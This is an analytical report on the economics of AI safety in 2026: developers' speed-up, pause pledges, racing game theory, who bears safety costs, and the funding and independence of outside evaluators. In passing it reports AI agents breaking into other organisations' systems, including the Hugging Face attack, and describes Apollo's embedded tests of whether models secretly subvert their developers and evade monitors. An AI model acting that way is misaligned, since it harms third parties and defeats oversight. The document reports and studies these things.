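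In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks in general overstate progress. He cites OpenAI's records of real research work, in which the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts implied. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument doesn't refute METR, but it is a good reason not to assume that "twice as fast" means "twice as useful".

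Readers also have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a plausible safety concern, but it also fits Anthropic's business interest, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence each reason accounts for.

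A smaller discrepancy is between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

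### Faster doesn't mean free

It is tempting to conclude that safety work costs no speed, since Anthropic did more of it and sped up anyway. But METR compared Anthropic in 2026 with Anthropic in earlier years, when it had weaker AI to help with research. The cost of safety is the gap between Anthropic as it was in 2026 and the same company, with the same AI, doing less safety work. Write A for the measured acceleration, G for what it would have been without the additional safety work and s for the share of speed that this work took away:

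A = G(1 − s)

A measured doubling is equally consistent with G = 2 and no slowdown, G = 2.2 and a slowdown of about 10%, or G = 2.9 and a slowdown of about 30%. METR didn't set out to separate these cases, and its range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to reveal a 10% slowdown.

METR's comparison covers the year to October 2026. Anthropic made its large transfers of staff to safety only near the end of that period or after it, and announced the 14-day rule and the training delay later still. Any slowdown from these measures would mostly show up in models that METR has not yet seen. Each week of delay also loses more progress now that the pace is faster. At double the old speed, a six-week delay loses as much progress as Anthropic used to make in twelve weeks.

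An experiment inside a company could measure the effect on research. Suppose a developer introduces a new safety control to half its research teams, chosen by lot, and to the other half two months later. During those two months, the effect of the control is

(change in output with the control) − (change in output without it)

If teams with the safety control go from 20 to 26 experiments a week and teams without it go from 20 to 30, both groups have sped up, but the control has reduced the first group's output by four experiments a week, or 13% of what they would otherwise have done. The time needed to reach a fixed improvement in a model would be a better measure than the number of experiments. Teams also share their findings, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. A responsible company would not switch the control off for half its staff when working with a dangerous model, but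 it could run the trial on weaker models.

Anthropic could test the effect of the 14-day rule by giving randomly chosen teams access to a new model after 14 days and others after 28, then comparing their progress in the two weeks between. Amodei already calls the rule an experiment, but it has no comparison group because it applies to everyone at once.

Measuring how long safety work delays a release requires records more than an experiment. A company could give its planned release dates to an embedded evaluator before the safety work begins, then note each week what is holding up the release. A week would count as a safety delay only if everything else was ready. These records would also address Tech Trenches' complaint that the November date was invisible. The effect on market position is the hardest to measure. Researchers could record how many months pass before a rival matches each of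 a company's models and check whether that gap shrinks after delays, but the result won't be precise because there are only a handful of delays a year and a few large competitors.

### Delay as the purpose

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argues that slowing development can be a goal of safety work rather than a cost. His first reason is that AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. His second is the Hugging Face attack, which convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worries that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

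Amodei thinks calls to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. Models then couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so studying them would have revealed little about later dangers. Current models show such behaviour, and researchers can learn from it. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he also wants to use the time for interpretability, testing and more careful operations.

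He acknowledges that if AI speeds up medical research, delaying it has victims too. In the same essay, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The harm from delay is one reason he calls a complete halt undesirable. Another is the risk that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

His November essay proposes a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. This would have a much stronger effect than Anthropic's 14-day wait. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, in August or September, and in September or October, which is roughly one every six weeks. A 14-day wait covers about a third of that interval. If the wait were 60 days and the pace stayed the same, capabilities researchers would always be at least one model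 behind the newest.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". This applies the argument about market position to countries, and its strength depends on the size of the American lead and on what China would do. Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips so that a slower America would still be ahead. China's Global Times attacked his plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Trump objects to slowing America and the Global Times objects to slowing China, so a plan that slowed both countries equally would not fully answer either objection.

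Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, suggested in September that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had itself delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. Companies can delay particular models on their own, as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all did in 2026. But these delays don't address Amodei's worry about the pace of the whole industry, because a company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up.

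Other critics suspect that the leading companies want to protect their lead. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules written for developers with large legal teams would let those developers write the rules and shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei, who says a lot about aligning AI, doesn't discuss how to align the officials who would control it. Alberto mentions a more cynical reading, that the September essay was marketing ahead of the share sale.

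The criticism that the plan protects incumbents applies to some parts more than others. Mandatory audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company almost as much as a large one, so they are a heavier burden on a small developer trying to reach the frontier. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier, however, restricts the leaders and gives their competitors time to catch up. Anthropic's motives may well be mixed, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would have little reason to ask for a waiting period.

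Mowshowitz makes the opposite objection. He thinks the safety standards Anthropic wants others to copy are "woefully inadequate", and that by racing to stay in front the company pushes everyone else to race too. If delay is the purpose, the delays so far are certainly small. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a six-week delay is about a ninth of one year.

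## Why might developers spend too little on safety, and who bears the cost when they spend?

Anthropic loses progress, and perhaps sales, because of its six-week delay. If the delay prevents an accident, most of the people it protects will have no connection with the company. Economists call a decision's effect on people who had no part in making it an externality. The July break-in was a harmful externality, because Hugging Face suffered the attack after OpenAI decided how to contain its agents.

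A safety measure benefits society if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, but the developer gains only if the measure costs less than the share of that harm it would bear itself through lost customers, repairs or lawsuits. Suppose a $10 million measure prevents $100 million of expected harm, 5% of which would fall on the developer. The developer would spend $10 million to save itself $5 million, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will turn the measure down, even if the manager fully understands the risk.

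### A game with two developers

Competition gives developers another reason to spend too little. Suppose two developers share a market worth 10, and adequate safety work costs each of them 2. If both pay for it or both skip it, they split the market evenly. If only one skips it, that developer releases its product sooner and takes 8 of the 10. Skipping also makes accidents more likely, and an accident hurts both developers because customers lose trust in the whole industry. Each developer's expected loss from accidents is 3 if both skip and 1.5 if only one does.

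| | B pays | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | A: 5 − 2 = 3; B: 3 | A: 2 − 2 − 1.5 = −1.5; B: 6.5 |
| A skips | A: 8 − 1.5 = 6.5; B: −1.5 | A: 5 − 3 = 2; B: 2 |

If B pays, A gets 6.5 by skipping and 3 by paying. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and −1.5 by paying. A therefore does better by skipping, whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both skip and end up with 2, although each would get 3 if both paid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

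A developer gains 3.5 by skipping safety work, whether or not its rival does the same. It gains 3 in market share and saves 2 on safety, but its own accident losses rise by 1.5. Even if skipping won no customers, the developer would still gain 0.5, because it ignores the 1.5 in losses that its skipping causes its rival. If customers punished skipping enough to leave a lone skipper with less than 4.5 of the market, both developers would do better to pay for safety.

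The table covers only the two companies, but the public may also be harmed. If each developer that skips causes expected public harm of 15, a liability law, which makes companies compensate the people they harm, would end the dilemma if skipping raised a developer's expected payments by more than 3.5. Courts would therefore need to recover only about a quarter of the harm. But if the 15 represents a 1% chance of a disaster that causes 1,500 in harm, and the company can pay only 200 before it goes bankrupt, its expected liability is at most 2 and it still skips. Liability is therefore weakest against rare, enormous accidents, the kind that worry frontier developers most.

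A rule that makes both developers pay for safety gives each of them 3 instead of 2, so a company can sincerely ask for a law that requires spending it won't do alone. The rule still needs enforcement, because each developer would gain 3.5 by breaking it. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed 7 to deter them.

### Racing models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and can choose any safety level s from 0 to 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety lowers a team's performance by one unit. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

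A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth se. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when

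s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, s = 1, if μ is at least en. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It rises with μ, because a large spread in capability means that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster for μ = 2.

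| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. This may not count against public assessments of capability such as METR's, because the model includes no information about safety, and evaluators could reassure rivals by confirming that a competitor hasn't cut corners. In a later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in very fierce races where cutting corners almost guarantees a win.

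In the model, teams suffer the disaster themselves and still take too little care, so racing can cause underspending even without harm to outsiders. This result depends on safety reducing performance, because otherwise no team would gain by giving it up. The model also assumes that there is one race with one prize, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. But in 2026 several frontier developers sold competing AI models, and more than one of them had agents that broke into other organisations' systems. The percentages show the direction of each factor's effect and are not forecasts.

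Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the price of compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance p and safety s:

p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the compute used for performance and safety, A and B measure how productive the developer is at each, and α and β measure how quickly each grows with compute. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and its chance of avoiding a disaster is s/(1 + s). Jensen and colleagues associate the safety tax with θ, which in their model measures how much safety a developer loses as performance rises, the reverse of a performance tax.

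When the developers are identical, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. (The paper's introduction appears to reverse this condition, but the derivation and graphs support this version.) If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, safety, s, changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, it rises by 19% when θ is 0.5 and falls by 16% when θ is 1.5. A tax on AI chips could therefore make development safer or more dangerous, depending on θ. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers know far less about how safety grows with compute than about how performance does.

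Subsidies can also backfire. A very large subsidy to one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can't keep up and it can be careful without falling behind, but a small one may only intensify the race. Even giving cheap compute to the developer that fears a disaster most can reduce overall safety, because its rival cuts corners to stay competitive. Governments that want to favour a "responsible" company should consider this risk, though the model leaves out the dangers of giving one company so much power.

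Jensen and colleagues couldn't solve their equations exactly, so they computed equilibria for many combinations of values and reported the patterns that held throughout. They describe these patterns as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results. In most of their examples, two developers choose once and can't leave the race.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if capability advanced faster than its safety procedures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if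 one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The careful developer corresponds to the one with a payoff of −1.5 in the two-developer game.

Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent measures. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, points to this kind of language in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) but accepts that readers could easily think the promise was binding. In the LessWrong comments on that piece, one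 reader thought it would be odd if an earlier promise to delay "if needed" had silently excluded the case where rivals don't delay.

The main change in version 3.0 of the policy is that Anthropic promises a lower level of protection and will add more in certain circumstances. Under the old policy, it planned strong protections and could weaken them if rivals did less. Now, if Anthropic has a significant lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors have strong protections, it will delay until it matches them. If a single competitor adopts a better measure at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

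This is a promise to spend on safety if the other developers do. If two developers both made it and could check on each other, they would get 3 each by spending and 2 each by not spending, so both would spend. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which circumstances apply. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and lists version 3.3 as taking effect on 26 May 2026.

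The revision fits the racing theory, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it wasn't responding to a rival that had overtaken it during a pause. A company that simply found its pledge inconvenient would also have reason to blame competition. Some of the obstacles also had little to do with rivals. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report describing the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

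Anthropic had already activated its "ASL-3" protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own in May 2025, and it later described their cost as reasonable. Version 3.0 kept them. The theory can explain this, since a developer will spend alone when the cost is small or when an accident would hurt it badly enough. OpenAI's decision to absorb the cost of its new monitoring also fits the theory, because it came after the company's own agents caused an accident.

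November's six-week delay is harder to explain. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation. Nine months later Anthropic slowed down, at least briefly. Perhaps it thought that its lead was big enough to allow a six-week delay, or that the security work would pay for itself. Its leaders may also care about more than profit. In the two-developer game, managers who gave the public's expected loss of 15 a quarter of the weight they gave their own profits would count it as 3.75, and would spend on safety regardless of what their rival did. But a company that keeps losing 1.5 eventually runs out of money, so goodwill is more likely to support short delays than long ones.

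Williams and Freund give another reason to doubt expensive promises that a company makes alone. If a company has to begin a costly pause once it admits that a model is dangerous, it has an incentive not to admit it. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause under its old policy, and on balance they would rather it be open about its limits than make a promise it wouldn't keep. They also argue that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November proposal for a compulsory waiting period was a step in that direction.

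### Who bears the cost after prices change

When a developer does pay for safety, it may be able to pass some of the cost on. How much it can pass on, and so the incidence of the cost, depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price. The elasticity of demand, E_d, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of supply, E_s, is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price they keep rises by 1%. In a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small added cost is

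E_s / (E_s + E_d)

Suppose a unit of AI service sells for $1 and a new safety requirement adds $0.20 to the cost of every unit. If the elasticity of supply is 2 and the elasticity of demand is 1, buyers bear 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of the added cost. The price rises to about $1.13, and sellers keep about 93 cents after paying for the safety work. Buyers purchase about 13% less at the higher price, and sellers also want to sell about 13% less because they keep about 7% less per unit, so the market balances.

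Buyers and sellers bear the same shares of the cost whichever of them pays the bill first. If the law made buyers pay a safety inspector $0.20 a unit, the market price would fall to $0.93 and buyers would again pay $1.13 in total.

Who bears the cost also helps explain why developers prefer a common rule to spending alone. If only one developer adds a safety cost, its customers can switch to a competitor. For example, if the demand elasticity for its product is 10 and its supply elasticity is 2, its customers bear only a sixth of the cost. Under a common rule, every developer faces the same cost, so customers can't avoid it by switching and demand is relatively inelastic. The rule therefore protects developers partly by shifting the cost to their customers.

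The elasticities for AI services are uncertain. Demirer and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the short-run demand elasticity for language-model tokens is just above 1, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026). Customers may respond more strongly once they have time to redesign their software or change supplier. The supply elasticity is even harder to estimate, because a developer can't quickly add computing capacity that it has to order years ahead. The table shows how much the elasticities matter for the same $0.20.

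| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Buyers' share | Price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (little spare capacity) | 1.1 | 15% | 3 cents |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 13 cents |
| 2 | 4 (customers have time to adapt) | 33% | 7 cents |
| 10 (capacity easy to add) | 1.1 | 90% | 18 cents |

Only the demand elasticity of 1.1 draws on data, and the other values are assumptions. The formula also assumes many competing sellers, but only a handful of companies sell frontier models. A monopolist facing a straight-line demand curve would pass half of the $0.20 added cost on to buyers. If demand elasticity instead stayed at 2 at every price, the monopolist would raise its price by $0.40, twice the added cost.

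Anthropic told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity. When a monitor takes up some of its chips, a company in that position may keep its prices the same but give customers less, for example by lowering usage limits. Prices for AI services also fall often, so customers may bear a safety cost by missing a price cut they would otherwise have received. Customers may therefore bear some of the cost of OpenAI's monitoring even though OpenAI promised not to bill them for it.

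Safety costs that don't grow with use, such as a $1 million evaluation before release, don't change the price that maximises profit, so the developer's owners bear them at first. If these costs keep smaller companies out of the market, customers may later bear some of them through weaker competition.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

Developers have to divide compute as well as money. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks which use of compute should get a smaller share when a developer does more safety research. Gan models a company that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and whose total compute doubles every six months. The model covers an 18-month "takeoff period", from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts.

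A regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible under two limits. Customers may lose services worth at most 11.5% of what they would otherwise have received during the takeoff period, and no stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. The danger at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)·F′]·e^(−S)

where F is the level of capability and F′ is its rate of growth. The term h(F) is the danger of spending time at a given level, and k(F) is the danger of each further step. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both.

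If the compute for safety work comes from serving customers, capability advances on its original schedule, but customers get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Safety researchers then have more time before each new capability level, but the world also spends longer at each dangerous level. Customers lose in this case too, because they wait longer for better models and for the research chips to become free to serve them.

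Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Which choice sacrifices less therefore depends on how much of the company's compute could serve customers once the takeoff period ends. Gan finds that above 63.5%, taking it from customers sacrifices less, because they would lose a lot if the period ended later. Below that threshold, taking it from capability research does. Customers would have 95% if they could use all the freed compute, far above the threshold, and would stay at 45% if they could use none of it.

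In the model, moving compute from customers to safety cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, partly because of when the compute is moved. A constant safety share of about 15% cuts the probability only to 58%. A plan that starts with more than a third of compute in safety, and reduces that share to 5% by the middle of the capability range, cuts it to 51% with the same loss of services. Early safety work is more effective because the knowledge it produces protects against more of the danger still to come. Customers also lose less early on, when models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

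Neither 75% nor 51% is an estimate of the real risk. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would reduce the probability of catastrophe to 40%. Much of the fall to 51% comes from assuming that safety research works well. When Gan starts from 25%, with a matching assumption about the pause, the same method reduces the probability to 14%. The main results also assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continued, a constant plan with the same service limit left the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

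The threshold is sensitive to the calibration as well.

| Change from the baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute (baseline: half) | 116.0% |
| Customers may lose up to 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Each extra unit of service is worth as much as the last | 36.5% |
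| The value of extra service diminishes much faster | 239.9% |

A threshold above 100% means that capability research is the cheaper source however much compute customers could use.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that its compute for safety should come from research rather than from customers. Gan calculates from its share prospectus that paying customers received at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went elsewhere. In the model, taking compute from research costs less in every case once research's share passes 64%. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%. If Gan's reading is right, the policy in the best-known result, where customers give up the compute, would be the more costly one for Anthropic under the model.

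The model has no prices, so it can't show who would bear the financial cost. It also treats the company as obedient and represents its rivals only by a deadline. Its comparison of the services customers would lose under each policy is useful, but the model leaves out the incentives that make developers underspend on safety.

### How much should society spend?

Gan takes the acceptable loss of services as given. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a sacrifice would be worth making. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers use as the value of preventing one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person. Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, or about 5% of GDP.

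Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison shows that a rich country can make a sacrifice of this size, but not that each dollar would reduce the risk from AI as much as it reduced the risk from Covid-19.

The most important unknown is how much risk the spending would remove. If it removed the whole 1% risk, it would be worth up to 5% of GDP a year. If it removed only a fifth of that risk, it would be worth up to $1,000 per person a year, or about 1% of GDP. If it removed none, any spending would be wasted. In the full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

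The blog post *Preventing the terminator scenario* gives the model's best level of spending under other assumptions: 8.3% of GDP if the risk is half the baseline, 5.9% if spending reduces the risk by a fifth instead of a half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their descendants. Because the range is so wide, the conclusion that society should spend much more is more reliable than any particular percentage. Jones said in an interview with Gilson (2026) that he couldn't name the exact right number. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

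Developers could not fund even the lower figure from their present budgets. US GDP is around $30 trillion, so 1% is about $300 billion a year. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, or about $22 billion at an annual rate, which is less than a tenth of that amount. Today's safety researchers also probably could not use $300 billion a year well, and spending more than their ideas required would remove less risk per dollar.

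Jones calculates what safety is worth to everyone, but not who should pay for it. According to Gan, Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research. Chipmakers, developers and customers would share the cost of such a tax, and those who respond least to price changes would bear the most. The tax would also make compute more expensive, which would make developers race more or less carefully depending on Jensen's θ.

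## Who pays outside evaluators, and does it affect what they report?

Outside evaluators cost very little to run compared with the companies they test. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, a large sum for a non-profit with fewer than 50 full-time staff. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure every 28 hours in the second quarter of the year. The source of an evaluator's money matters more than the amount, because regulators and customers may rely on its reports to judge whether a developer's other safety spending has worked.

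### Where evaluators get their money

METR's funding has grown quickly. CNBC (2026) reports that it received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. Donors may pay their newer commitments over several years, but even over three years, that would be about $24 million a year. METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

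METR accepts no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct. Its earlier rule was looser. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

Critics still question METR's independence. They include David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who points to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. One public tie is through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports METR and whose main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment in Anthropic. Such a connection could make an evaluator gentler with one company, though donors who fear a catastrophe could also push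 it towards alarming conclusions.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent audits, accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies, which METR would refuse. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI in January 2026. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. Its donors also include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer with a commercial interest in audits becoming common. Brundage sees the employees' gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability.

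Commercial evaluators raise money from investors. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Irregular, a security company that assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI, raised $80 million in 2025. Their investors expect a return, which has to come from customers, and AI developers are the most obvious customers.

OpenAI offers to pay every outside assessor. In its November 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI said it pays in cash, credits for using its models, or both, and that some assessors decline. It also promised that payment never depends on the results. The offer extends to non-profits such as Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, and Transluce, which builds tools for studying model behaviour, so a non-profit evaluator may still take company money.

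Developers also have one shared fund, the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023 with philanthropic donors. Together they committed more than $10 million. The fund makes research grants and doesn't assign auditors to companies.

### Access, compute and staff time

Evaluators that refuse money from developers still depend on them for other things. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR acknowledged that the free tokens it receives and its work with unreleased models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies".

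The free tokens are probably a smaller problem than access to unreleased models. At about $16 per million, the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid in their agent tests, 10 billion tokens would cost $160,000, which METR could now pay itself. But only the developer can provide access to an unreleased model, and it can refuse without breaking any contract.

Staff time is another contribution that rarely appears in anyone's accounts. Engineers have to set up secure access, explain the data and sit for interviews. If six evaluators each needed ten hours of the developer's staff time a week for four months, the total would be about 1,000 hours, or half a working year for one engineer. The developer pays for this time but also gains influence over the assessment, which slows down when the engineers are slow to answer.

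Developers also decide how long an assessment lasts. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, said the companies "have all the bargaining power". Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may be refused access next time if it objects to a short test.

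### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators at Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" at his company. Six days later Anthropic announced that it would work with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead the evaluations. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch models develop in training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees.

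Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. That could include training evaluators and building tools, so the figure isn't the price of auditing Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, in which the non-profits would use their own funds.

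Accenture has other reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. NPR reports that this business encourages companies to use Anthropic's tools, and that neither firm's press release about the evaluations addressed the potential conflict.

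On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting out minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. Frontier developers should not own or govern them, have other significant commercial business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Accenture appears to fail the second condition because it helps sell Anthropic's products. That doesn't show that its findings will be wrong, but Anthropic could have avoided the problem by choosing a firm without that business.

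On 29 September, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. CNBC noted that the autumn's promises left open how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them and who they should report to.

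### What the contracts allow

OpenAI signed its first agreements for embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organisations credible partners but says the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which calls for much less than employee-like access.

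The main arrangements at the end of 2026 are as follows.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays the evaluator | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | No industry standard yet exists |
| METR at Anthropic, August to October | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied free tokens | METR, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | METR, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
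| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear; OpenAI's policy is to offer payment | Apollo, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear, as with Apollo | Transluce, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear, as with Apollo | Goodfire, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

Apollo's terms are the best known. Six of its researchers will spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. They will test four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers, that demanding tests don't provoke subversion, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI limits Apollo's access to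 agreed claims, models and periods.

OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's two reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge its work. It may publish information learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

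These terms are better than those in the sample contracts OpenAI published in 2025. Those contracts required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated the assessor's own work and the contract terms as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published excerpts didn't limit its right of refusal to those grounds.

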